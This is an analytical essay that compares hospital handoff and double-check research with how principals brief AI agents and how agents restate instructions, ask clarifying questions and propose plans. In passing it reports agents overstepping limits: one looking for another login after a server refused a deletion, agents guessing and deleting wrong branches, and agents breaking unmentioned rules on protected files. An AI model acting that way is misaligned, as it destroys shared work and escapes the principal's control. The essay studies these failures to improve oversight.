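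The evidence for I-PASS would also have been rated low on study design alone, since most of the studies compared hospitals before and after a change. The reviewers raised the grade partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit and similar methods had helped in fields such as aviation. In the journal version of the review, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nearly all the evidence of benefit comes from the developers of I-PASS. They add that studies elsewhere with stronger designs more often found no benefit, though these mostly measured outcomes less sensitive to handoffs. Anyone who gives less weight to theory could reasonably rate the evidence for I-PASS low too.

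The two methods are also hard to compare, because the I-PASS studies covered only physicians and the SBAR studies mostly nurses.

### Does the summary itself help?

Hospitals adopted the receiver's summary together with many other changes. In the nine programmes, residents attended a two-hour workshop, practised handoffs in simulations and studied a computer module. Senior physicians learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and a publicity campaign promoted the method. Any of these could have reduced errors, even without the summary.

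An earlier study by the same group gives a reason for doubt. On two children's wards, errors fell 46%, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, compared with a 23% drop in the nine programmes. Those wards used a format that ended with "any questions?" and did not list a summary by the receiver. The staff also moved handoffs to a quiet room and combined separate handoffs into one. In Argentina, by contrast, the summary became routine but harm did not fall.

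The hospitals differed in too many ways for this comparison to show that the summary is useless. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give every unit the same training and choose at random which units also used the summary.

Physicians may also give the summary less often than the studies suggest, because they were being observed. At Johns Hopkins Children's Center, residents used all five elements in more than 75% of the handoffs that senior physicians watched. *I-PASS Adherence and Implications for Future Handoff Training* (Hughes et al., 2019) reports an anonymous survey of the residents about their unobserved handoffs. Only 6 of 51 (12%) said they used all five elements in more than 75% of these, and the same number said they gave a summary that often. Six months later, after more observation and rewards such as free breakfasts, 4 of 50 said they used all five that often.

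More than half of the residents (58%) said they chose to leave out the summary, describing it as easy to forget, slow, or redundant when the patient was straightforward. Yet all of them thought I-PASS had some benefit for safety, and 20% cited the better understanding that comes from the summary as a reason to use the method. Only about half of the hospital's residents answered, and they were estimating their own behaviour. Still, if residents elsewhere behave similarly, the 83% and 88% rates in the larger studies overstate how often receivers give a summary on an ordinary night. Hughes and colleagues point out that residents may be adapting the method sensibly, and that a handoff without all five elements can still be good.

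### Briefing an agent

These studies concern clinicians, so applying their lessons to AI agents is inference. A principal who gives an agent a long task is handing it over in much the same sense, and each element of I-PASS has a counterpart in the brief. The branch-deletion task from earlier could look like this:

| Element | What the brief should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How much damage a mistake could do | "The whole team uses this server, and we may not be able to recover a deleted branch." |
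| Patient summary | The current state and how it came about | "Forty branches have piled up since the last release." |
| Action list | What to do, and who does it | "Delete the ones already merged into the main version. The payments team will deal with its own." |
| Contingency planning | What to do if something goes wrong | "If the server refuses a deletion, stop and tell me. Don't look for another login." |
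| Synthesis by receiver | What the agent takes the task to be | "I'll delete merged branches from the server, leave the payments team's alone, and stop if a deletion fails." |

The contingency plan is probably the most useful addition to a read-back. In the earlier example, the agent that went looking for other credentials would have known what the principal wanted if the handoff had included a line about failed logins. But a plan only helps if the principal foresees the problem and the agent follows the plan.

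The agent's summary probably serves fewer purposes than a physician's. An agent does not mishear a typed brief and can usually reread it later, so the summary is useful mainly for exposing a misreading. It has to be specific to do that. For example, a list of branch names could reveal a disagreement about which branches count as merged.

When an agent gets stuck and hands a decision back to the principal, SBAR may suit the message better. The agent could report that the server blocked the deletion of six branches (situation), that someone changed those branches last week (background), that a colleague is probably still using them (assessment), and that it suggests leaving them alone (recommendation). The principal could then decide without reconstructing the whole task.

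### Resuming after a break

When a task outlasts a single session with an agent, the agent in the next session may have to rely on notes from the previous one, much as a night physician relies on the day physician's account. Useful notes would separate what the agent has checked from what it has assumed. "34 branches deleted, confirmed against the server's list" is safer to rely on than "cleanup mostly done". The notes should also include the principal's restrictions, since an agent that knows only that six branches remain might try another login to finish the job.

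At a shift change, the day physician is still there to correct the incoming physician's summary. An AI agent's earlier session may no longer be available to answer questions, so the new session's summary closes the loop only if someone else checks it. The principal, who gave the original instructions, could do that. For facts such as which branches still exist, the new session can check the notes against the server, which would also reveal any changes colleagues made during the break.

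### Passing work to a second agent

An agent may also delegate part of a task to a second agent, which may have only the information the first one passes on. The main danger is that a restriction gets lost, and even a small risk at each handoff adds up over a chain. If each handoff preserves a restriction with probability *q*, independently of the others, the restriction survives *n* handoffs with probability *qⁿ*. With an illustrative *q* of 95%, a restriction such as "leave the payments team's branches alone" would survive five handoffs only 77% of the time. If a summary by each receiver let the sender catch and repair half of the losses, the figure would rise to 88%.

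The first agent can compare the second agent's summary with its own brief, but the two will match even if the first agent misunderstood the principal, just as a read-back can correctly repeat a wrong order. Passing on the principal's original words with the brief would give the second agent a chance to notice the mistake. It would also help preserve details that a fixed format leaves out. *Patient Handoff Protocols*, a summary of research on hospital handoffs, warns that staff sometimes pass on only the information a protocol lists and omit other valuable details. An agent filling in a standard form could do the same.

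A handoff should assign responsibility as carefully as it conveys information. If two agents can both delete branches, the brief should specify which one will do it and which will check the result. Otherwise, each may leave the check to the other. The agent taking over the work should receive only the authority its part requires; for example, it does not need permission to delete old branches if it only has to list them.

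Software could make receivers summarize more consistently than residents do, for example by blocking delegated work until the second agent has written a summary. That would prevent forgotten summaries, but would not ensure that anyone compares them with the original instructions. Requiring a summary for every small file search would also take time for little benefit, as the residents found with straightforward patients. Requiring one makes more sense when a misunderstanding could do lasting damage, such as when an agent is about to delete something from a shared server.

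## When do hospital checks stop catching errors?

Hospital checks tend to stop catching errors when staff can complete them without looking for the answer themselves. A nurse can sign for a dose after a colleague has announced what it is, and a doctor can click "confirm" without reading the patient's name. In both cases, the hospital records a completed check. The best evidence on what makes checks catch errors comes from two large studies, one of nurses giving medicines and one of clinicians ordering by computer.

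### Two nurses and one dose

A second nurse can catch some errors that a read-back cannot, because they can compare the medicine in the first nurse's hand with the written prescription. The check is independent if the second nurse does this without hearing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the first nurse tells them what to expect. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) quotes a nurse's description of the usual exchange, in which one nurse shows the bottle and says "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and the other says yes or no. If the first nurse has misread the prescription, the second will probably still say yes, because the bottle matches what they were told.

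Suppose a nurse checking carefully overlooks one error in ten. Two nurses working independently would both overlook only one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If the second nurse instead accepts the first nurse's result without checking 80% of the time, both would miss 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 8.2%, of errors. The second nurse would catch only 18% of the errors that the first missed. These numbers are illustrative, and even independent checkers can make the same mistake, for example if a label is badly printed.

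In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how a dose had been checked then compared what the child had received with the medical record. For most medicines, hospital policy required an independent double check, in which nurses do not share details beforehand. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 (1.0%) had an independent one, 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed one, in which nurses did share details, and 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

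These compulsory checks made no clear difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore compatible with a double check lowering the odds of an error by 35% or raising them by 21%, or with any effect in between.

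That does not rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks. The comparison also depends on only 231 doses without a full check, and nurses may have skipped the check when they saw little risk. The study cannot show whether independent checks work, because the nurses made so few. The time and money spent on checks are clearer. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year.

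Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff made the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

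### Checks that nurses chose to make

The Sydney nurses could give another 1,577 doses without a second check. These were lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and inhaled drugs. The nurses asked a colleague to check 416 of them anyway, and errors were less common in the checked doses (29 per 100) than in the unchecked ones (37 per 100). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses.

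Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the better result. The explanation might be that nurses chose when to ask for a check. A nurse who is unsure asks a colleague a specific question, such as whether the dose is right for the child's weight, and both know the answer could be no. A nurse who asks because the rule covers nearly every medicine may have no particular doubt to resolve. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this explanation.

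When nurses chose to ask for a check could also explain the result. They asked more often when they were not multitasking, and they probably made fewer errors at those times anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for how careful a nurse was being that day. The nurses' choices could also have hidden part of the benefit if they asked for help with the hardest doses, which would have had more errors than the rest without a check.

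The difference between chosen and compulsory checks could easily be due to chance, even though only one of the two results is statistically significant. The ratio of 0.71 to 0.89 is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.2 if the two groups of doses are treated as independent. The study gives a reason to suspect that chosen checks work better, but a trial would have to confirm it.

A cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double checks after staff had come to see them as a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to make the checks independent had failed. It recorded four errors a year afterwards, compared with six to eight before. However, those counts came from incident reports, and staff report only a fraction of errors.

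### Clicking and typing

Clinicians who order tests and drugs by computer sometimes place the order in the wrong patient's record. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found a way to count these errors without relying on anyone to report them. Their retract-and-reorder measure searches the records for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for another patient within the next 10 minutes.

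The researchers investigated 223 such events and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2%. Using this measure, they identified an estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009. Voluntary reports had previously suggested about nine a year in an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

The predictive value does not show how many errors the measure misses. The measure finds only orders that the clinician noticed and corrected, while the orders most likely to hurt someone are those that nobody noticed. Researchers who use it must assume that whatever prevents the corrected errors also prevents the unnoticed ones. That assumption is reasonable because both begin with the same kind of slip, but the measure cannot test it.

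Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. One group ordered as usual. The second saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them, much as a user clicks to approve an AI agent's action. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, clicking reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.72 to 0.98) and typing reduced them by 40% (0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). The intervals do not overlap, so typing very probably worked better than clicking.

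Both prompts may have reduced real errors by more than these figures. About 24 of every 100 events in the group without a prompt would have been false alarms, which a prompt about identity would not obviously prevent. If typing cut the total from 100 to 60 and those 24 remained, real errors fell from 76 to 36, or by 53%. The same calculation gives 21% for the click.

A clinician can click out of habit while already thinking about the order. To type the initials, they have to recall them or look at them, which gives them a chance to notice that the wrong record is open. But typing also takes longer than clicking, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from producing the initials and how much came from the pause.

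### Pauses and photographs

A pause seems to help too. *Intercepting wrong patient orders* describes a prompt in five emergency departments that made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The Hospitalist reports that the reduction was still 25% two years later, so clinicians had not simply learned to ignore the prompt. The click in the randomised trial produced a smaller reduction, which suggests part of typing's benefit came from the delay. The comparison is rough, though, because this was a before-and-after study in different hospitals.

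The prompt took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, compared with about six minutes for read-back of telephoned laboratory results. That works out at only about three seconds per order, but the prompt prevented an error in just 0.06% of orders, while read-back exposed one in 3.5% of calls. If a check takes time *t*, a share *p* of actions are wrong, and the check stops a share *c* of those, the time spent per error stopped is *t*/(*pc*). A quick check can therefore take a lot of time per error stopped if errors are rare.

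In an eight-week project in an emergency department, clinicians had to re-enter the patient's identity when placing an order. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell by 35%. This is close to the randomised trial's 40% reduction for typing.

Photographs of patients do not interrupt anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, compared with 186 when it did not. After adjustment, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph. Staff photographed the sickest patients less often, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient orders for them, which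 would have made photographs look less useful than they were.

Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events when the patient's record had a photograph, across 3.4 million ordering sessions in three children's hospitals. Neither study was randomised, and the overall trends do not fit the estimated effects well. In Boston, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about two percentage points a month. Orders with a photograph had 53 fewer events per 100,000 than orders without one, so the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 a month, but the reported fall was only 0.19. In the children's hospitals, the overall rate fell by 24%. A 40% reduction could produce that only if about 60% of sessions had a photograph, and the figure for the whole study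 was 17%. Unless the published figures are wrong, other things must have been changing too. A randomised trial of photographs, described in AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable*, could give a firmer answer.

Hospitals can also make patients easier to tell apart. Newborn babies often have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson", which look alike in a list. One intensive care unit began including the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", and the odds of a near miss fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was another before-and-after study, but the change adds no work for the clinician placing an order.

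### Checks made for the signature

Sutherland and colleagues spent 230 hours watching staff on three children's wards in England, where two registered nurses had to sign for most medicines. The researchers concluded that primed checks had developed as a way to satisfy this rule, and called them "performative at best". One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday and had not changed in three shifts. The nurse was probably correct about that dose, but anyone who reasons this way every time will miss a change in the prescription.

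Some rules also seemed arbitrary to staff. A nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone, but needed a second nurse if the child used it with a yellow spacer, a plastic tube that makes inhaling easier. One hospital introduced barcode scanning to enforce its checks, but some labels did not scan and the equipment was often unavailable. Nurses overrode the system and signed by hand so children would get their medicine on time.

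In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar reasons for skipping or weakening a check: interruptions, heavy workloads, no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the medicine was low-risk. In one British children's hospital, nurses carried out 11 of the 15 steps in a double check at least 90% of the time. They independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although a second opinion seems most useful at that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with errors planted in a mock hospital room, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

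Managers can't see this from signatures. A nurse who recalculates the dose leaves the same entry in the record as one who only nods, so a hospital that counts signatures can report nearly perfect compliance even when hardly anyone does the check.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

This may have happened with surgical checklists. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items for an operating team to go through together, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

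The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant fall, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. A later analysis of children's operations in Ontario also found no improvement.

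The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the study almost rules out a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but a smaller one remains possible. If the fall in deaths was real and due to the checklist, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in the 106,370 later operations. The complication rate did not change, which makes that less likely, but hospital billing and discharge data record complications poorly.

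Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the result was probably because the checklist "was not actually used". Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but their own staff supplied the figures. In The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Leape cites a British study in which observers found compliance of 55% before surgery and 9% after it. He also thought three months was too short to see an effect, and argued that Ontario should not have made the checklist compulsory so early.

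In a Dutch hospital that required the checklist, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklists were fully completed and did not fall among the others. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this difference, which would otherwise strongly support Leape. A team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a checklist, and the patient is more likely to die whatever the team does.

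Urbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit. Staff often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Both explanations could be partly right. Lack of preparation is a weaker explanation because, although the province did not require teams to train together, 97 hospitals said they had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist.

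A voluntary programme in South Carolina had better results. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) examined deaths after surgery in hospitals that completed it. Mathias (2017) reports that the death rate in 14 such hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the state's other 44 it rose from 3.5% to 3.71%. As with the Sydney nurses who chose to check, the hospitals that chose and completed the programme may have been more committed to safety in general.

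### What a working check needs

The case for independent checks rests mostly on reasoning, because no good study has compared them with primed ones. A checker who starts from the first person's answer can repeat that person's mistake, and the compulsory checks in Sydney, nearly all of them primed, showed no clear benefit. The closest evidence is a simulation with planted errors, in which 7 of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check found the error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to single-check. Those numbers are too small to rule out chance, and most of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

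Having the checker produce the answer has the best support, because Adelman and colleagues tested it in a large randomised trial. But the trial covered only one kind of error, and typing a patient's initials is easier than recalculating a dose. If the results on photographs hold up, they suggest that people can also notice a wrong patient without producing anything, as long as the important fact is hard to overlook. Looking at the right step is not always enough. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and missed the error.

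A check also works only if the checker might refuse. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews and observation. Zhao and colleagues found that junior nurses hesitate to challenge senior ones. In the simulation with planted errors, some second nurses reassured or hurried a colleague who had rightly raised a concern. One clinician quoted in *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* wanted the more experienced person to do the checking, since that person would find it easier both to spot a mistake and to say no.

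There is moderate evidence that checks work better when nurses have enough time for them. Errors fell after hospitals introduced the forced pause, and nurses often blame rushed checks on their workload. In one survey that Zhao and colleagues cite, 41 of 48 nurses called interruptions a barrier to double-checking, and 31 said they could not always find a second nurse. But extra time does little if the checker doesn't use it to look for errors. The compulsory checks in Sydney took more than six minutes each, far longer than it takes to type a patient's initials.

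## Does it help when an AI agent restates its instructions?

A restatement helps when the agent adds something the principal did not say, such as which files it will delete. The principal can then notice if this differs from what they meant. Repeating the principal's own words helps very little. Researchers have rarely tested restatement by itself, so most of the evidence comes from studies of clarifying questions and plans.

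### Grounding, and two ways to confirm

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other, a process they called grounding. A listener might nod, say "uh-huh", give a fitting answer or repeat what they heard. They move on once both people believe the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose, so people may repeat a telephone number digit by digit when a nod would be enough for gossip. Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low, and that the easiest way to confirm something depends on the medium.

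Designers of telephone booking systems face the same trade-off. With explicit confirmation, the caller hears "You want Boston, yes?" and has to answer before the booking continues. With implicit confirmation, the caller hears "Flights to Boston on which day?", which shows what the system recognized while collecting the next detail.

Explicit confirmation adds an exchange for every item. Implicit confirmation adds none if the system heard correctly, but if it heard "Boston" when the caller said "Austin", the caller has to correct the city while being asked about dates. Suppose the system mishears one city in ten, and fixing the error takes one more exchange after an explicit question but three after an implicit one. Explicit confirmation adds an average of 1.1 exchanges per city (1 + 0.1 × 1), and implicit confirmation adds 0.3 (0.1 × 3). These illustrative numbers leave out the errors that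 callers miss. If a fifth of misheard callers don't notice the wrong city in an implicit confirmation, 2% of callers end up with flights to the wrong place. That error rate may be tolerable while callers are browsing, but not once they have paid.

Voice agents tend to confirm details explicitly when a small error would matter. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, treats reading back codes, dates and amounts as standard practice and does not penalise it as needless questioning. A read-back can look redundant in a transcript because speech recognition sometimes turns different sounds into the same text, but the user who hears it may still notice that the agent has the wrong code.

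Confirmation also has to come early enough. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to run. Some voice agents start preparing an action before the user has finished speaking, so a late correction such as "no, Austin" may have to cancel an action as well as interrupt the agent's speech. A text agent that states its interpretation and continues without waiting for a reply is using implicit confirmation, which is reasonable if the principal is reading and the first steps are easy to undo.

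### How often do agents ask?

An agent can ask about a gap in its instructions only if it notices the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the difficulty of noticing gaps to training, which mostly teaches language models to answer questions rather than to judge when to ask them.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove much of the detail from the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Without an explicit instruction to interact, the six models they tested almost never asked for the missing details. The researchers then gave the models either the full or the stripped description and told them, with varying insistence, that they could ask.

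With the most insistent wording, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions about 18% of the stripped descriptions and asked needless questions about 3% of the full ones. With neutral wording, it failed to ask questions about 44% of the stripped ones. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked needless questions about 93% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

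In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on tasks much like the "clean up old branches" case, including deleting stale branches and removing a temporary branch from a remote copy. They wrote each of 69 tasks in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

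Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something definite to ask about, such as which of four branches the user means, while a vague action or a risk of damage does not.

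The agents often guessed. Among runs in which they acted, the share that affected a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named one exact object to 75.1% when it was least specific. The researchers switched off all requests for approval, so these figures describe agents working without supervision. They also used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models may guess less.

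The software around the model, often called a harness, also affects how often the model asks the user questions. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex, but in only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

Prompting alone may not be enough to make agents ask useful clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training looks more promising. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time.

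### What are the answers worth?

Users' answers can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more of the stripped-down problems than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, but Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models asked good questions because they searched the code first. They asked roughly four per problem, mostly about things they could not have found in the code. The user in these tests was another language model that had the full description and always replied. Real users may be less patient or may not know the answer.

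The benefit also depends on what is missing from the instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 48 tasks in seven versions, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. Agents that asked a question received no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing.

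The rules included bans on opening protected files. When the instructions left the rules out, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke at least one rule every time. People do leave such rules out, which is a reason to fail an agent for breaking them, even if that may seem harsh when nobody mentioned them.

Answers about rules may still be useful despite the small gain. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, so a gain of 3.2 percentage points implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules (3.2 ÷ 76.5). An agent that can finish the job has little reason to suspect that a rule is missing.

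A restatement might work better than a question in these cases, because the agent does not have to suspect a problem. If the agent says it will take a password from the team's settings file, the principal can say that the file is off limits. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### A read-back of requirements

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a step closer to the medical read-back. The agents had to find out what a customer wanted from a system that turns everyday questions into database queries. The researchers took 17 requirements, such as a target for accuracy and a limit on response time, from the records of a real four-month project. A language model played the customer. It opened with a request that left out 14 to 17 of them, then answered the agent's questions from a fact sheet.

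Across 450 conversations with 15 models, the agents' final documents correctly included 60% of the withheld requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, included just over 80%, while open-weight models included 42 to 49%.

Besides the requirements the agents failed to ask about, 874 of the 4,122 that the customer did disclose (21%) were missing or wrong in the final documents, counting each conversation separately. These figures are approximate because a language model did the scoring. A human reviewer who rechecked 51 of its judgments about the documents agreed with 71% of them.

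The read-back took place when the agent submitted its document. A language model compared each line with the fact sheet, and the program answered "confirm" if the facts supported the line, "correct" (with the right answer) if they contradicted it, and "can't say" otherwise. The conversation then ended. The corrections went with the document to the building stage, but the agent could not ask about them or revise what it had written.

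The loop in this study stayed partly open, because nobody checked that the agent had understood a correction. When a physician corrects a dose, the nurse should repeat the corrected dose so that both know the correction got through. Every system in the study was built from a corrected document, so there is no way to tell from the results how much the corrections helped.

The procedure checks each line against what the customer knows, but it doesn't check whether the document is complete. If an agent leaves out a requirement, there is no line to correct. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the withheld requirements but omitted the limits on response time, which were crucial to the project. The customer could still confirm every line of such a document. A human customer reading the whole document might notice the gap, but a line-by-line comparison would not reveal it.

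The "can't say" answer reflects a difference from medicine, where a physician knows which dose they ordered. A principal may not have decided what they want. In another conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked when to start and stop measuring response time, which the customer had not decided. The agent recorded this as an open decision instead of making up an answer. Asking for precise details can therefore help principals notice what they still have to decide.

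### Do people check plans more carefully?

A plan is a longer restatement that explains how the agent understands the goal and what it will do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. It suggests that users scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because they can compare a plan with their own goal. But users may also reject a sound plan because they want the work done another way, and Anthropic does not give the reasons for the rejections.

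The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If half of all plans contained an error and users caught 78% of those, they would reject 39% of plans without rejecting any sound ones. If only a tenth of plans contained an error and users caught every one, they would also have to reject about a third of the sound plans to reach 39%.

The comparison with single actions is also uneven, because a task may have one plan but many actions. If users had a 3% chance of rejecting each action, independently of the others, they would reject at least one action in 39% of tasks with 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Counted by task, users may object to actions about as often as to plans.

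Some changes that users make to an agent's plan are clearly preferences and don't imply that the agent made a mistake. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, illustrate their plan mode for spreadsheets with a user who removes debt payments from a household budget and asks for a chart. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to buy tickets from a museum's own website rather than from another seller.

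Kumar and colleagues also had 24 people make spreadsheets with and without the plan mode. With the plan mode, participants made fewer changes later and rated the tool more highly, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. This fits the idea that planning lets people express their preferences earlier, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in the workbooks.

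Other rejections do catch mistakes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases one from a person who spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when the project already had one. Someone who knows the project can spot that easily. Only 1.8% of the reports were about bad plans, while 11.5% were about agents departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. Serious faults in plans may therefore be less common than the 39% suggests, although people may not report a bad plan they caught in time.

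The closest test of the two explanations is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people received six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and an agent that proposed a plan for each. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about as readily as the sound ones. Their trust matched the plan's quality 81 to 97% of the time for sound plans, but only 3 to 21% of the time for flawed ones.

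Another 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. On average, their changes made all three sound plans slightly worse. They improved one flawed plan, in which the agent had put two transactions into a single step and would have carried out only one, but the task was still done correctly for only 10 to 13% of the people who could edit that plan, compared with none of those who could not.

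The participants were online workers doing invented errands. A developer reviewing a plan for their own software knows far more and has more to lose, so developers probably catch more errors. But the experiment shows that people can make frequent changes to plans and still miss the errors in them. *Plover* (2026), which tested an agent that operates ordinary computer programs, also found that users struggled to form an accurate picture of a proposed plan before it ran.

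The 39% is therefore stronger evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them than that they would catch a dangerous step. Rejections over preference are still useful. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users step in to fix errors, but also when the agent is not doing what they prefer, often after giving incomplete instructions. When a plan prompts a user to state a preference they had left out, it corrects a misunderstanding, even if the agent made no mistake.

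### "Clean up old branches," restated twice

Suppose a person types "clean up old branches," meaning the copies on their laptop, but the agent thinks they mean the copies on the shared server.

In the first version, the agent replies, "You'd like me to clean up the old branches. Shall I go ahead?" The principal says yes, and the agent deletes the team's branches. The confirmation is explicit, and anyone reading the log would see a closed loop. But the instruction didn't specify which copies to work on, what counts as old, or whether to delete the branches or only list them. With two possibilities for each, the instruction has eight possible readings. The agent's restatement fits all eight, so the principal's yes doesn't rule any out.

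In the second version, the agent first looks at the branches without changing anything, then writes, "I'll delete 40 branches from the shared server and leave the copies on your laptop alone. I've counted a branch as old if nobody has changed it since March. Eleven of the 40 have never been merged, so deleting them could lose your colleagues' work. Shall I go ahead?" This message fits only one of the eight readings. A principal who meant the laptop can object on reading "shared server".

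This version also helps a principal who did mean the server, since they may not have known about the eleven unmerged branches and could now ask the agent to keep them. If the agent attaches the list of branch names, one might remind the principal that the payments team looks after its own branches, a rule they forgot to mention. However, the principal cannot check the number of unmerged branches from memory, so they must trust the agent's count or look at the server.

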